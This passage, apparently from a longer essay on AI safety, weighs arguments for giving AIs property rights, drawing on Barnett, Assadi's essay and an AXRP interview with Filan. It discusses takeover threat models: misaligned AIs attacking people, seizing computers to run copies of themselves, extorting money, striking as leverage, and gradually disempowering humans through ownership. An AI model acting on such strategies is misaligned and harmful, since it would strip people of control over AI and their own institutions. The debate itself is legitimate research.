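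Barnett answers that crime usually doesn't benefit criminals, because societies change their rules when it starts to. He also expects people to keep enough physical control in the near term to retaliate. Later, he thinks, AIs would have as little reason to harm people as modern people have to harm hunter-gatherers. The pandemic calculation also assumes a risk-neutral AI, but a sufficiently risk-averse one would refuse the gamble. The comparison with hunter-gatherers is less reassuring, because settlers have often wanted their land.

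### Property when human labor is worth nothing

Salib and Goldstein's argument assumes that people have something to sell, and it fails once that stops being true. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi tries to do without that assumption. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs. He imagines people living off what they own, protected because the AIs also have an interest in property being secure.

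Guive Assadi's main example is Alaska, whose residents and businesses own roughly $1 trillion in assets. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution and take them. He thinks the biggest reason they don't is that every other owner would fear being next, and people would stop working and investing. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, he adds that Russian industrial output fell by 80% after the Bolsheviks confiscated land and factories, though the country was also fighting a civil war.

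The host, Daniel Filan, objected that AIs could take property only from those who did no useful work. Assadi replied that weaker AIs would expect to become obsolete one day and would not want such a rule. Even the strongest AIs might depend on the weaker ones, which could go on strike or destroy the computers they ran on. Filan pointed out that the strongest AIs could run copies of themselves on any computers they seized, which makes conquest more tempting than it would be in Alaska. The two speakers left open whether the computers would be easy to destroy.

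Assadi accepts that his argument fails if AIs can coordinate perfectly, or if a single AI outgrows everyone else and so has nobody to fear. He put the chance of a runaway improvement in AI software at 5–10%, but he last edited the essay in January 2026, ten months before METR attributed most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to help from AI. He also concedes that British colonists in Tasmania took everything from a people with whom they shared no legal system, but he considers a repeat less likely if AIs join the human economy gradually.

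Filan also wondered why anyone would build an AI that could keep its wages. Assadi answered that companies would have a commercial reason to build AIs that wanted to pay them back, or that the law could give companies a share of the wages. Filan thought a company able to make an AI hand over its pay could make it safe in other ways. Assadi agreed that property rights would have little purpose if alignment were guaranteed forever, but expects later AIs to drift away from the goals of the first ones.

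### Losing control without a war

In an online discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a reader asked whether capable AIs with property rights would soon own everything. People might then lose control of the economy, and perhaps of their governments, through ordinary sales and contracts. Even if these rights prevented a war, they would not stop this gradual disempowerment and might speed it up.

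Salib and Goldstein's ban on buying political influence addresses part of this worry. They also argue that trade could make people immensely wealthy. Barnett and Assadi are more willing to accept the loss of control. Barnett thinks a comfortable retirement for people would make creating such AIs worthwhile, even if some of the AIs extorted money. Assadi describes a future in which people collect income from their property while AIs do all the work.

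People would still have to keep that property. *On Owning Galaxies* says that people who believe today's company shares will one day buy galaxies lack imagination about the future. Assadi's argument applies best to open confiscation, which would alarm every other owner. It applies less well to taxes and rule changes that shrink human wealth a little each year, because no single step would frighten AIs enough to object.

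Some critics would withhold property rights until developers were confident that an AI shared human values. That would avoid enriching a misaligned AI, but it would also leave such an AI with no lawful way to get what it wanted at the stage when Salib and Goldstein think it is most likely to attack.
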